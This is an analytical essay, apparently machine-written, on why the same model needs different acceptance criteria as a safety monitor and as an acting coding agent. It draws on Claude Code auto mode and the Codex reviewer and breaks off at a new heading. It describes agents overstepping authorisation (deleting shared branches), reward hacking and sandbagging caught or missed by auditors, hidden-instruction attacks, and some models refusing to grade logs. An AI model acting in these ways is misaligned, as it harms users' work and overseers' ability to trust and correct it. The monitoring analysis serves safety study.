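# Why the same AI model needs different acceptance criteria as monitor and as actor

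## Actors, monitors and acceptance criteria

In AI coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, a language model reads files, writes code and runs commands on a person's computer. Some commands do irreversible damage, so both companies offer a setting in which a second model checks what the agent is about to do. The checking model is usually a general one that could have done the agent's work itself, and sometimes it is the same model running a second time. Good results in one job may then seem like good evidence that the model is fit for the other.

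Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post of March 2026, describes a case from the company's log of its agents' misbehaviour. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work within a software project, and copies of it can sit on the user's own machine (local) and on a server that colleagues share (remote). The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to match some of them and issued a command to delete those, though the user may have meant only the local copies. The post uses the case to illustrate what a second model should stop, since the request was vague and the deletion destructive and irreversible. The second model has the user's request and the agent's command, and must allow or block the deletion.

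An actor is a model whose output takes effect in the world. A monitor is a model that judges another model's actions and flags, blocks or approves them. An acceptance criterion is the measured result a model must reach before anyone may use it in a given role.

A benchmark score records how a model did on a fixed set of problems, and people can rank models by it without having any particular use in mind. It becomes an acceptance criterion only when someone names a role, sets a threshold and can justify that threshold. Anthropic's monitor, for example, missed 17% of a small set of real dangerous actions. Anthropic called this a substantial improvement for users who had switched off all checks and arguably a step backwards for users who read every command with care, so the same score supports opposite decisions for the two groups. Later in the year, Anthropic came closer to a true criterion.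 Before making the monitor standard for most individual users, it spent several months testing whether the arrangement was at least as safe as an average user clicking through approval prompts, as its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) recounts. Anthropic still recommends that a person review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems.

Neither test measures how well the monitoring model would clean up branches itself. A criterion for that job would cover which branches the model deletes and whether it deletes anything else.

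### How much authority a monitor has

Some monitors only measure what happened. Anthropic had a model grade coding sessions from May and June 2026 on two scales from 0 to 10, one for how severe any harm was and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. The grades let the company compare how often serious unintended harm occurred under manual approval and under automatic checking. A wrong grade distorts a statistic but doesn't affect the session, which has already run. A monitor like this one, which reads records of actions after the fact, is an offline monitor.

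The sessions in that study had reached the grader because a separate safety pipeline had flagged them for review. A monitor that flags sessions has more authority than one that only measures them, because people rely on it to choose which records to read and may never review a harmful session it misses. Still, a person reviews each flagged session before any consequence follows.

A gate decides whether an action may run before it runs, and no such person reviews its decision. In the branch case, the remote branches stay in place if the gate blocks the action and are deleted within seconds if it approves.

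A monitor with still more authority could replace the action with one of its own. Instead of refusing the deletion, it might issue a command that removes only the local branches. Neither Claude Code nor Codex gives its monitor this power. After a refusal in Codex, the agent still writes the next command, but the monitor influences it. According to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for the Codex monitor, the agent receives the monitor's reasons and an instruction to continue only by a materially safer route, or else to stop and ask.

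A gate is therefore partly an actor, because its verdict takes effect in the world. If it wrongly approves the deletion, colleagues lose work. If it wrongly blocks a deletion the user wanted, the job stays undone and the agent looks for another way to do it, which may be better or worse. An offline monitor can make the same mistakes without affecting the branches. A monitor that replaces the command is almost entirely an actor, because it has to solve the agent's original problem of working out which branches are old and which copies the user meant.

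### How Claude Code's auto mode works

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs most commands or changes files. Users approved 93% of these prompts by Anthropic's count in March 2026 and 97% by its count in August. These rates suggest that many people click without reading. The alternatives were a sandbox (a closed-off environment that limits what a command can reach), which takes work to configure, or a flag that turns off all the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a middle option in March as a research preview, in which a gate that the company calls the classifier replaces the human approver. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in this mode.

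Most actions never reach the classifier. Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, gives a fixed order of steps, and the first step that applies to an action determines the outcome.

Claude Code applies the user's own rules first. A rule can allow a kind of command, forbid it or require a prompt, and it normally works without any model's judgement. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which acts before the classifier and which the classifier cannot override. By June 2026, about half of active terminal users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and many of those rules let the agent run, for example, any Python script without asking. A script can do almost anything, so such a rule would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. Claude Code therefore suspends very broad allow rules while auto mode is on.

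Next, Claude Code approves read-only actions and edits to files in the project's folder. The user can inspect and reverse those edits with version control, the software that keeps a project's history. Writes to a few protected places, including the agent's own configuration, are exceptions and go to the classifier even when an allow rule matches.

Everything else also goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, and changes to files elsewhere on the machine. The command that deletes remote branches is a shell command that changes something, so it goes to the classifier unless the user has written a rule for it.

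The classifier receives only the user's messages, the agent's tool calls apart from simple lookups, and the project's file of standing instructions to the agent. Claude Code removes the agent's prose because it could sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and removes the results that tools return because a web page or file may contain planted instructions. In the branch case, the classifier therefore receives neither the list of branches that the server returned nor any remark from the agent that all of them were stale.

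When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. When the classifier received only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. The arrangement Anthropic chose also has a drawback. If the agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. To supply some of the missing context, Claude Code now checks for unsaved changes to a project itself before a command that would discard them, and passes the result to the classifier.

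The judgement has two stages. In the first, the model is instructed to err towards blocking and answers only yes or no, without reasoning. If it decides not to block, the action runs. Otherwise, the model receives the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. The first stage stops many harmless actions. The second releases most of them but also lets through a few dangerous actions that the first had caught.

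In both stages, the model first compares the action with a list of things to block, then looks for exceptions, and finally checks whether the user authorised that particular action. Being related to the user's goal does not make an action authorised. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a request to "clean up old branches" does not cover a mass deletion on a shared server.

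When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to proceed. In the March design, the agent received the classifier's reason and an instruction not to route around the decision. In most sessions today, it receives only a fixed notice that the classifier blocked the action. The user can retry the blocked action by approving it manually. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, auto mode pauses and the prompts return. In March, if nobody was there to answer a prompt, Claude Code ended the session at this limit, so a string of mistaken blocks could end a long job. In such sessions, it now refuses the action and lets the agent continue.

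The classifier's authority varies even within a session. An agent can hand part of its task to a helper called a subagent. The classifier can refuse the assignment before the subagent starts, and it can block the subagent's individual commands. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything the subagent did but can only attach a warning to the results.

### One model in both roles

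In March 2026 the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default is now Claude Sonnet 5, which Axios' *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work* (2026) presented as a lower-priced model for autonomous tasks such as coding, planning and using a browser. Users can also choose Sonnet 5 as the agent, so that one copy of the model proposes the deletion and another decides whether to allow it. If the agent is Sonnet 4.6, the classifier is also Sonnet 4.6, unless Anthropic has set a different one from its servers. LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, designed the auto mode of its coding agent so that the model doing the work also reviews the proposed actions.

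Codex follows the same pattern. OpenAI describes its reviewer as "itself a Codex agent with a narrower job than the main agent". It reviews the main agent's requests to act outside its sandbox. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, it reads tool results and the agent's visible messages, and it can also run read-only checks. In April 2026 the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). Developers could also select GPT-5.4 as their working model in Codex. *Purpose-Built Agent Models* (2026) reports that a code change that month replaced the reviewer model's name with the label "codex-auto-review", so it is harder to tell which model does the reviewing today.

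If the models are alike, the reason for a second call is that the tasks differ. Trębacz and colleagues argue that OpenAI optimises the main agent to finish what the user asked for, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. The reviewer answers one question about one action and has no user request to complete. A company can test its answers separately.

### Counting a monitor's errors

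A monitor can err by letting a harmful action through (a miss, or false negative) or by flagging or blocking a harmless one (a false alarm, or false positive). The table uses invented counts for a gate that judges 10,000 actions.

| | Gate blocks | Gate allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 80 (caught) | 20 (misses) | 100 |
| Harmless actions | 99 (false alarms) | 9,801 | 9,900 |
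| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The miss rate is the remaining 20%. Precision is the share of alarms that flag harmful actions, here 80 out of 179, or about 45%. The base rate is the share of all actions that are harmful before any monitor intervenes, here 1%.

Developers often have to trade recall against precision, and which they favour depends on the job. When OpenAI trained its coding model gpt-5-codex to review code as well, it chose to give up some recall for better precision, reasoning that people bypass a check that raises too many false alarms.

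Precision also depends on the actor. Suppose the agent improves until only 10 of its 10,000 actions are harmful. The gate still catches 80% of harmful actions and stops 1% of harmless ones, but it now catches 8 harmful actions and raises about 100 false alarms, so its precision falls to roughly 7%. In practice, the base rate of harmful actions is hard to know. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 720 went to the reviewer, which refused 7. Those 7 refusals do not give the base rate, because some of the refused actions may have been harmless, some of the 713 approvals may have been mistakes, and the reviewer never looked at the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox.

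Recall and precision don't apply to the agent that cleans up branches, because it raises no alarms. Its record consists of the branches it removed and the ones it should have left alone. Sonnet 5 can serve both as that agent and as the gate that approves or blocks the agent's commands. What evidence is needed to accept the model in each role?

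## What misses and false alarms cost in each role

Someone who asks Sonnet 5 to clean up branches wants the old branches gone and accepts some risk of losing work. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on what would happen otherwise. An engineer might do the job, another model might do it, or the branches might stay on the server. Let π be the share of the agent's actions that are harmful, L the average loss from a harmful action, v the average value of a harmless one, and A the value per action of the alternative. The agent is acceptable as an actor if

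(1 − π)·v − π·L > A

The gate that checks the agent cleans up nothing itself. Its only benefit is that it reduces loss. Without a gate, the expected loss per action is π·L. A gate with recall r still misses some harmful actions, and those misses cost π·(1 − r)·L. If it also blocks a share f of harmless actions, and each false alarm costs c, the false alarms add (1 − π)·f·c. Running the gate costs k per action. The gate reduces the total loss if π·L is larger than these three costs together, which simplifies to

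π·r·L > (1 − π)·f·c + k

The left side is the harm the monitor stops, and the right side is the burden of stopping it. The value of the agent's successes, v, drops out because the agent does its useful work with or without a monitor, except for work that a false alarm delays or spoils, which c covers. The harmful share π appears in both rules but has opposite effects, since a high π counts against the actor but favors using a monitor by giving it more to catch.

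The monitor's rule makes three simplifying assumptions. It treats a blocked action as harm fully avoided, although an agent may do the same damage by another route a moment later. It also assumes that the harms a monitor catches are as severe, on average, as the ones it misses. A gate that stopped 83 deletions of stale branches and let through 17 deletions of live databases would have 83% recall and very little value. Finally, the rule compares the monitor with no check at all, though other baselines are possible.

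### A worked example

Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. Each harmful action takes up 1,000 minutes of an engineer's time, or about two working days, and each false alarm takes up one minute. The gate catches 83% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless ones, the rates Anthropic published for auto mode in March 2026. The other numbers are invented.

Without the gate, the 100 harmful actions cause a loss of 1,000 units each, or 100,000 in total. With it, 17 harmful actions get through, for a loss of 17,000 units. The gate also blocks 0.4% of the 99,900 harmless actions, and these roughly 400 false alarms add about 400 units, bringing the total loss to about 17,400. The gate therefore reduces the loss by about 0.83 units per action, so it is worth running as long as each check adds less than that.

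Only about 17% of the gate's alarms are correct, because it stops 83 harmful actions and 400 harmless ones. (Its miss rate is also 17%, by coincidence.) Low precision does little damage here because a correct alarm prevents a thousand times as much harm as a false one causes.

An actor that got 17% of its actions harmfully wrong would be a disaster. Over 100,000 actions, it would do 17,000 harmful things and cause 17 million units of damage. Each harmless action would have to be worth about 205 units to cover that damage, compared with about 1 unit for the agent in the example. The gate's 17% is a share of only the 100 harmful actions, while an actor's 17% is a share of everything it does.

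The gate's case weakens as the agent improves. The table keeps the same gate and the same 100,000 actions, and leaves out running costs.

| Harmful actions | Cost per false alarm | Loss without gate | Loss from misses | Loss from false alarms | Loss with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100,000 | 17,000 | 400 | 17,400 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 170 | 400 | 570 |
| 1 | 5 | 1,000 | 170 | 2,000 | 2,170 |

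When one action in 100,000 is harmful and each false alarm causes 1 unit of loss, the gate still cuts the total loss to just over half of what it would be without the gate, though a modest running cost would cancel the gain. If each false alarm causes 5 units of loss, the gate more than doubles the total, and the agent would have to take at least 2.4 harmful actions per 100,000 for the gate to break even. The gate has the same recall and false-alarm rate in every row, and would get the same score on a fixed test.

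The rule also sets a minimum precision. Leaving running costs aside, an alarm is worth raising if the chance that it is right, times L, exceeds the chance that it is wrong, times c, so the break-even precision is c / (L + c). In the first row this is about 0.1%, far below the gate's 17%. In the last row it is about 0.5%, but the gate's precision has fallen to 0.2%.

### Auto mode's two stages

Anthropic had to trade off misses against false alarms when it designed the classifier's two stages, and it measured the effect on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls from employees' use of Claude Code, which gave the false-alarm rate. The second was 52 real overeager actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. This set is small because the agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to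 notice and label it. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, such as sending sensitive files in web requests or hiding passwords in web addresses.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but the classifier then misses about nine of the 52 overeager actions instead of three or four. Both miss rates are rough estimates because there are so few cases.

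Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on how much loss each false alarm causes. In the worked example, the first stage alone would miss 6.6 harmful actions and raise about 8,500 false alarms. At 1 unit per false alarm, the loss would be roughly 15,100 units, compared with 17,400 for both stages, so Anthropic would have done better to leave the second stage out. Adding the second stage reduces the loss only when each false alarm counts for more than about 1.3 units. At 5 units, the loss would be about 49,000 with the first stage alone and about 19,000 with both.

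The second stage adds little compute, because few actions reach it and the system can reuse most of the processing from the first.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistaken something in the session for the user's consent. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the classifier would treat this as permission for the agent to overwrite the project's history on the server. Anthropic tried to reduce these misses by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no change that did more good than harm.

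### When a false alarm is cheap

A false alarm in auto mode usually leads to one retry, because the agent tends to find an acceptable alternative without anyone having to read anything or wait. Trębacz and colleagues report a similar pattern for Codex. Their snapshot of 10,000 actions included seven refusals. The agent continued by a safer path after four of them and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times for the same work.

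False alarms would be much more disruptive if every block ended the session. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a job with 200 harmless actions to check would have only a 45% chance of finishing. With the first stage alone, which has a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, it would have almost no chance.

Auto mode pauses after twenty blocks, so false alarms can still halt a job. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions to collect twenty false alarms. At 8.5%, it would take about 235, which a long job could easily reach. These figures assume that false alarms occur at random, but in practice they probably cluster, because a classifier that gets the user's intent wrong on one action will tend to get it wrong on the agent's next attempt too. Three blocks in a row also bring back the prompts. A user at the keyboard loses only a few seconds to this, but a job left running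 overnight may sit idle until morning.

Retrying also does harm when the work is urgent. An agent that is rolling back a faulty release while customers can't log in may have only one quick way to do it. If the gate wrongly blocks that, every minute the agent spends looking for another way prolongs the outage. A gate could therefore be worth running on ordinary days but harmful during an emergency, even if its false-alarm rate stays the same.

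A high false-alarm rate can also lower recall, because people switch off checks that keep interrupting them, and a monitor that is off catches nothing, whatever its recall in testing. Claude Code's manual prompts offer some evidence of this. Users approve nearly all the actions they are asked about, and by mid-2026, according to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. Users don't ignore every request for approval, however, since they rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented.

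### When people read the alarms

If a person has to check each alarm, even a correct one costs something. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, set out a rule for OpenAI's code reviewer, which comments on proposed changes for a developer to read. A comment is worth making if the following quantity is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

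The middle term applies to every comment, right or wrong, and it raises the break-even precision. If checking an alarm takes 50 units in the worked example, the break-even precision rises from 0.1% to about 5%. The gate with 17% precision would still be worthwhile, but by a much smaller margin. Some correct comments also fail the test. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of flagging a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook, which may not be worth the reader's time.

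This is why OpenAI gave up some recall for precision in the reviewer. Developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, which suggests that at least half were useful. However, developers can ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one.

OpenAI makes the opposite choice for the automated checks it uses while training models to write code. It prefers checks that catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise more false alarms, because no developer reads those alarms. The training checks can also use extra information about the task, whereas the deployed reviewer often has to infer what the developer intended. Trębacz and colleagues warn that using one verifier for both jobs "risks failure in both". Even two monitors that look for the same bugs may therefore need different acceptance criteria.

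When a team has a fixed amount of time to review alarms, a false alarm does little harm until the reviewers are fully occupied. After that, each extra alarm leaves another one unread. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, based its threshold on how many false alarms its reviewers could handle. It uses monitors to search the records of its own tests for agents that cheat or hide their abilities, and it estimated that its researchers could handle a false-alarm rate of about 5%. To find out what its monitors caught at that rate, METR built a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts, described in its *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), and tested the monitors on the part that people had fully reviewed.

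The best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good score, and 78% of sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately performs below its ability. Some misses were glaring. One agent that was supposed to make a program faster had made the clock run a thousand times slower, and the monitor gave it a suspicion score of zero.

### Auditing agents' logs

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated METR's tests a year later with some of the same models and several newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to grade the logs at all when given METR's original instructions.

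Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but are not a feasible way to catch nearly every instance of it. The same error rates can suit one purpose and not the other. If 1,000 of 100,000 transcripts contained sandbagging, an auditor with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would flag 800 of them, along with 4,950 good transcripts. People would have to read all 5,750 flagged transcripts to find the 800 bad ones, and would still miss the other 200.

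To estimate how common sandbagging is, nobody has to read all of those alarms. If a is the share of transcripts that the auditor flags, then a = π·r + (1 − π)·f, and so

π = (a − f) / (r − f)

The auditor flagged 5.75% of the transcripts. Subtracting the 5% false-alarm rate and dividing by 0.75 gives 1%, the true share. Epidemiologists correct the results of imperfect screening tests the same way. If the error rates are known, this calculation corrects the total even though individual verdicts remain unreliable.

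For rare behaviour, that measurement has to be precise. If the auditor's real false-alarm rate were 4.5% and the analyst assumed 5%, the estimate would come out at about 0.3% instead of 1%. Changes over time are easier to measure than levels, because a constant false-alarm rate cancels out when you compare one month with the next. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a project that ran AI judges over 8,600 real coding transcripts. The judges looked for agents that oversold their success or weakened the processes meant to monitor them, partly to track whether such behaviour was becoming more or less common. Such a comparison can still mislead if a new agent misbehaves in ways the judges recognise less often.

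The measured recall may also not hold for real misbehaviour. METR found only 103 examples of unprompted reward hacking and no severe unprompted sandbagging. It produced most of the sandbagging examples by instructing a model to underperform, then removing mentions of those instructions from the model's recorded reasoning. The sandbagging in these examples was often obvious, whereas METR expects that real sandbagging could be impossible to detect from a single transcript. The proportions in METR's collection cannot serve as base rates either, because METR looked for misbehaviour when choosing which transcripts to review.

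Running costs are small for auto mode but can be large for an audit. When METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, a 2026 hack by a swarm of AI agents, it had to examine about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Hall and Thompson put the cost of the AI analysis at roughly $400,000, or about $300 per transcript, although part of the money went on analysing other material, including a message board that the agents had left behind. Such a cost can make sense for a serious incident, where L is very high and the transcripts are already suspect, but it would be absurd for routine coding sessions.

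Both recall and running costs can change quickly. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested AI models as checkers of policy research papers. Recall on papers with a single error rose from about 30% with the first reasoning models to 99% with the best model of July 2026, about eighteen months later. The lowest price at which a model reached 50% recall fell roughly 90-fold in a year. A monitor that was too expensive last year may therefore pass the rule today. But the 99% figure isn't enough to show that the best model passes, because the paper measured precision on an earlier model.

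### The lowest precision that still helps

A retry does little harm only if the agent's next attempt is about as good as the one the monitor rejected. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested what happens when a false alarm makes a model doubt a correct step. Four small open models solved maths problems step by step and gave a confidence rating after each step. Theron cut off some solutions just after the first wrong step, replaced the model's rating with either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. Theron then did the same after correct steps. The low rating stood in for a monitor's alarm, which was false when the step was correct.

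The table shows the share of attempts that ended in the right answer when the model had instructions to re-examine its work if its confidence fell below 50%. Each pair gives the share for the high rating first, then the low rating.

| Model | After a wrong step | After a correct step | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 3.5% → 38.5% | 90.3% → 81.2% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0% → 38.0% | 89.8% → 84.0% | 27.7% |
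| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.6% → 32.5% | 76.2% → 53.4% | 58.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.9% → 9.4% | 69.3% → 58.3% | 81.4% |

Theron computes the break-even precision as the loss from doubting a correct step, divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from doubting a wrong one. This is c / (L + c) again, with c and L measured in right answers. For Mistral, an alarm on a wrong step adds 2.5 percentage points and an alarm on a correct step removes 11, so the monitor helps only if more than four in five alarms are right.

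These thresholds are far higher than the 0.1% in the worked example because the harm from a miss and the harm from a false alarm are much closer in size. A gate that blocks a deletion prevents the whole loss, at least for the moment. An alarm that only raises doubt leaves the repair to the model, and all four models reached the right answer in fewer than 40% of attempts after a wrong step. At these thresholds, a monitor with 50% precision would improve the results of Phi-4 and Qwen but worsen those of Llama and Mistral, so whether to use it depends on the model as well as on the monitor's precision.

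The individual thresholds are less certain than the pattern. Phi-4's threshold is based on only 25 problems, and its drop after correct steps was not statistically significant. All four models are also far smaller than the ones behind current coding agents, and maths problems involve no irreversible actions. Theron placed each alarm exactly at the first wrong step, which a real monitor would not always do.

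A monitor that checks every step has more chances to do harm than the thresholds reflect. If it raises a false alarm on 5% of correct steps, a solution whose first mistake is at the sixth step has only a 77% chance of reaching that step without a false alarm.

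## Comparing a monitor with having no safeguard

The rule for accepting a gate compares it with no check at all. That comparison suits a user who has switched off Claude Code's permission prompts. A user who reviews each prompt already has a safeguard and needs to know what changes when the gate replaces that review.

The marginal benefit of a monitor is the reduction in expected loss that it adds to its baseline, which is whatever check would otherwise be in place. Let m₀ be the share of harmful actions that run under the baseline, and m₁ the share that run once the monitor is there. Let b₀ and b₁ be what each arrangement costs per action, counting false alarms and people's time. With π and L as before,

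marginal benefit per action = π·(m₀ − m₁)·L − (b₁ − b₀)

With no check, m₀ is 1 and b₀ is 0, which gives the earlier rule. Under any other baseline, stopping harm counts in the monitor's favour only if the baseline would have let that harm through. A monitor that stops nothing extra can still be worth having if it costs less than the check it replaces.

### Four baselines

When a user has switched off all checks, every harmful action runs. Auto mode's classifier missed 17% of the real overeager actions in Anthropic's test. At that rate, it would stop 83 out of 100 such actions.

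Replacing a careful reviewer with the gate is much harder to justify. Suppose someone reads every command and misses only 5% of the harmful ones (an invented figure). If the gate takes over, 17 harmful actions in 100 get through instead of 5, and the time the reviewer saves has to outweigh the 12 extra. This is why Anthropic judged the same 17% miss rate so differently for careful reviewers and for people who skip permissions. The company aimed auto mode at the second group, and at tasks where careful approval takes more effort than the added safety is worth.

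The break-even reviewer catches 83% of harmful actions. Anthropic's 52 test cases can't show how many users reach that level, because some of the cases came from sessions in which an employee had already caught the action and refused it.

Many users are present but approve permission prompts out of habit. Claude Code users approve 97% of them. That rate doesn't measure how many harmful actions they approve, since most prompts concern safe commands. If 1% of prompts were harmful, a user who refused 3% might be refusing every harmful one. Measuring how many harmful commands users catch requires planting some and counting the refusals.

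The baseline can also be an existing monitor. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic some that had got past Anthropic's classifier. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context about the environment it protects. On a second set of attacks, which Anthropic never saw, the revised classifier caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, according to Anthropic, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The revised classifier therefore catches 93 more of every 100 such attacks than having no monitor would, but only 5 more than the old classifier.

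A monitor's own score can therefore be a poor guide to what it adds. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic had commissioned, tested coding agents with malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But with no checks at all, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so there was almost nothing left for auto mode to stop. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded with no checks and 5.83% with the Codex reviewer on. The Codex arrangement had the worse result, yet its monitor had the larger marginal benefit by far, about 13 percentage points. (OpenAI has since updated the reviewer, so the figures may have changed.)

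*OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, reports a similar mismatch. The best guardrail judged 79.9% of individual actions correctly, but adding it to an agent reduced unsafe completions only modestly and didn't change the share of tasks the agent completed safely.

### The study of 1,053 testers

To measure how habitual approvers respond to a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what was described to them only as a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran.

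The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also published the number of commands that only one of the two stopped, so subtraction gives the number that both stopped and the number that neither stopped.

| | Classifier blocks | Classifier allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refuses | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approves | 800 | 110 | 910 |
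| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Of 1,053 dangerous commands, the human alone catches 143, the classifier alone catches 937, and the two together would catch 943. Adding the classifier would therefore raise the human's catch rate by 76 percentage points, while adding the human would raise the classifier's by 0.6 points. Auto mode replaces the human with the classifier, so with approvers like these it misses 6 more dangerous commands than the two together would, and it spares the user nearly all the prompts.

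Testers were also least useful where the classifier failed. They refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, testers would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses instead of 6.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The classifier's lead therefore grew from roughly 72 percentage points to 84 in long sessions, which are the ones users most want to leave unattended.

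The result has several limitations. The code was unfamiliar and belonged to nobody in the study, so testers had nothing to lose by approving a destructive command. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. Anthropic ran the study on its own product while preparing to make that product the default. The 13.6% figure is also an average, and each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result can't distinguish a careful minority who would refuse nearly all of them from a population in which everyone refuses about one in seven. If such a minority exists, the gate could still leave them worse off.

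Human baselines differ greatly between settings. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve or refuse each action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven, over four times the rate in Anthropic's study. They had only 18 prompts to read, all in plain language, and should have refused more than a third of them. Even so, they let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport 88% of the time.

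In another group, a model approved eight routine actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants made the final decision and often said yes, so they blocked only 53.9% of those seven. The difference between the two groups is small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that the model's filtering improved protection. It did reduce participants' workload, since they handled 10 prompts instead of 18 and spent about 120 seconds instead of 142.

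### Flagged sessions from real use

The graded coding sessions from May and June 2026 avoid the artificial setting. They came from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data, and Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged every session. Among the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that rated 7 or higher out of 10 for severity, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. A rating of 7 corresponds to deleting rows from a live database. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level that Anthropic tested.

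These users were working on their own projects, and the comparison measures harm done rather than prompts refused. But users chose their own mode. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed customers for Anthropic, including Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto. Kunsman uses auto mode for most work but switches to verifying each call by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. If many people do the same, manual sessions include more of the work that could cause severe harm, so they would look worse even if manual review and auto mode's check were equally good.

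The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the pipeline flagged sessions in each mode. If it flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual approval sessions, perhaps because they run longer, auto mode would have a higher overall rate of seriously harmful sessions.

### The argument that some monitoring is better than none

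In March, Anthropic wrote that its classifier "doesn't need to be flawless to be valuable". *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues more generally that in safety-critical work, people mostly fail by overlooking things, while AI checkers mostly fail by raising needless warnings. According to the paper, as long as the AI only advises or audits, these errors are largely uncorrelated, and even an inaccurate checker makes the whole system safer.

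In its simplest form, the argument is that a monitor that catches something is better than none. The conclusion follows if four premises hold:

- Alarms are cheap compared with the harm they prevent.
- Nobody removes another check when the monitor arrives.
- People and agents stay as careful as they were.
- The number of risky actions doesn't grow.

Alarms that cause little disruption are the easiest of these to defend for auto mode, where a false alarm usually leads to one retry. But a monitor can also cause harm that a count of retries leaves out. *AgentGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail for coding agents. Three reviewers compared 300 guarded runs with what the agent did unguarded. The guardrail prevented an abnormal action in 129 runs and introduced abnormal behaviour in 7. In 55 runs, including 29 of those 129, the agent also left undone some harmless work that it could have finished.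 A few of these gains and losses may be due to chance, since an agent rarely does the same thing twice. The guardrail clearly did more good than harm, but one with lower recall could cause nearly as much disruption and prevent much less.

Auto mode doesn't satisfy the premise about other checks, because it exists to replace the human approver. Replacing approvers like the 1,053 testers loses very little protection, but replacing a reviewer who misses only 5% of harmful actions more than triples the number that get through. For a user who reviews that carefully, auto mode should be compared with their own review, not with having no safeguard.

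### How people behave behind an automated aid

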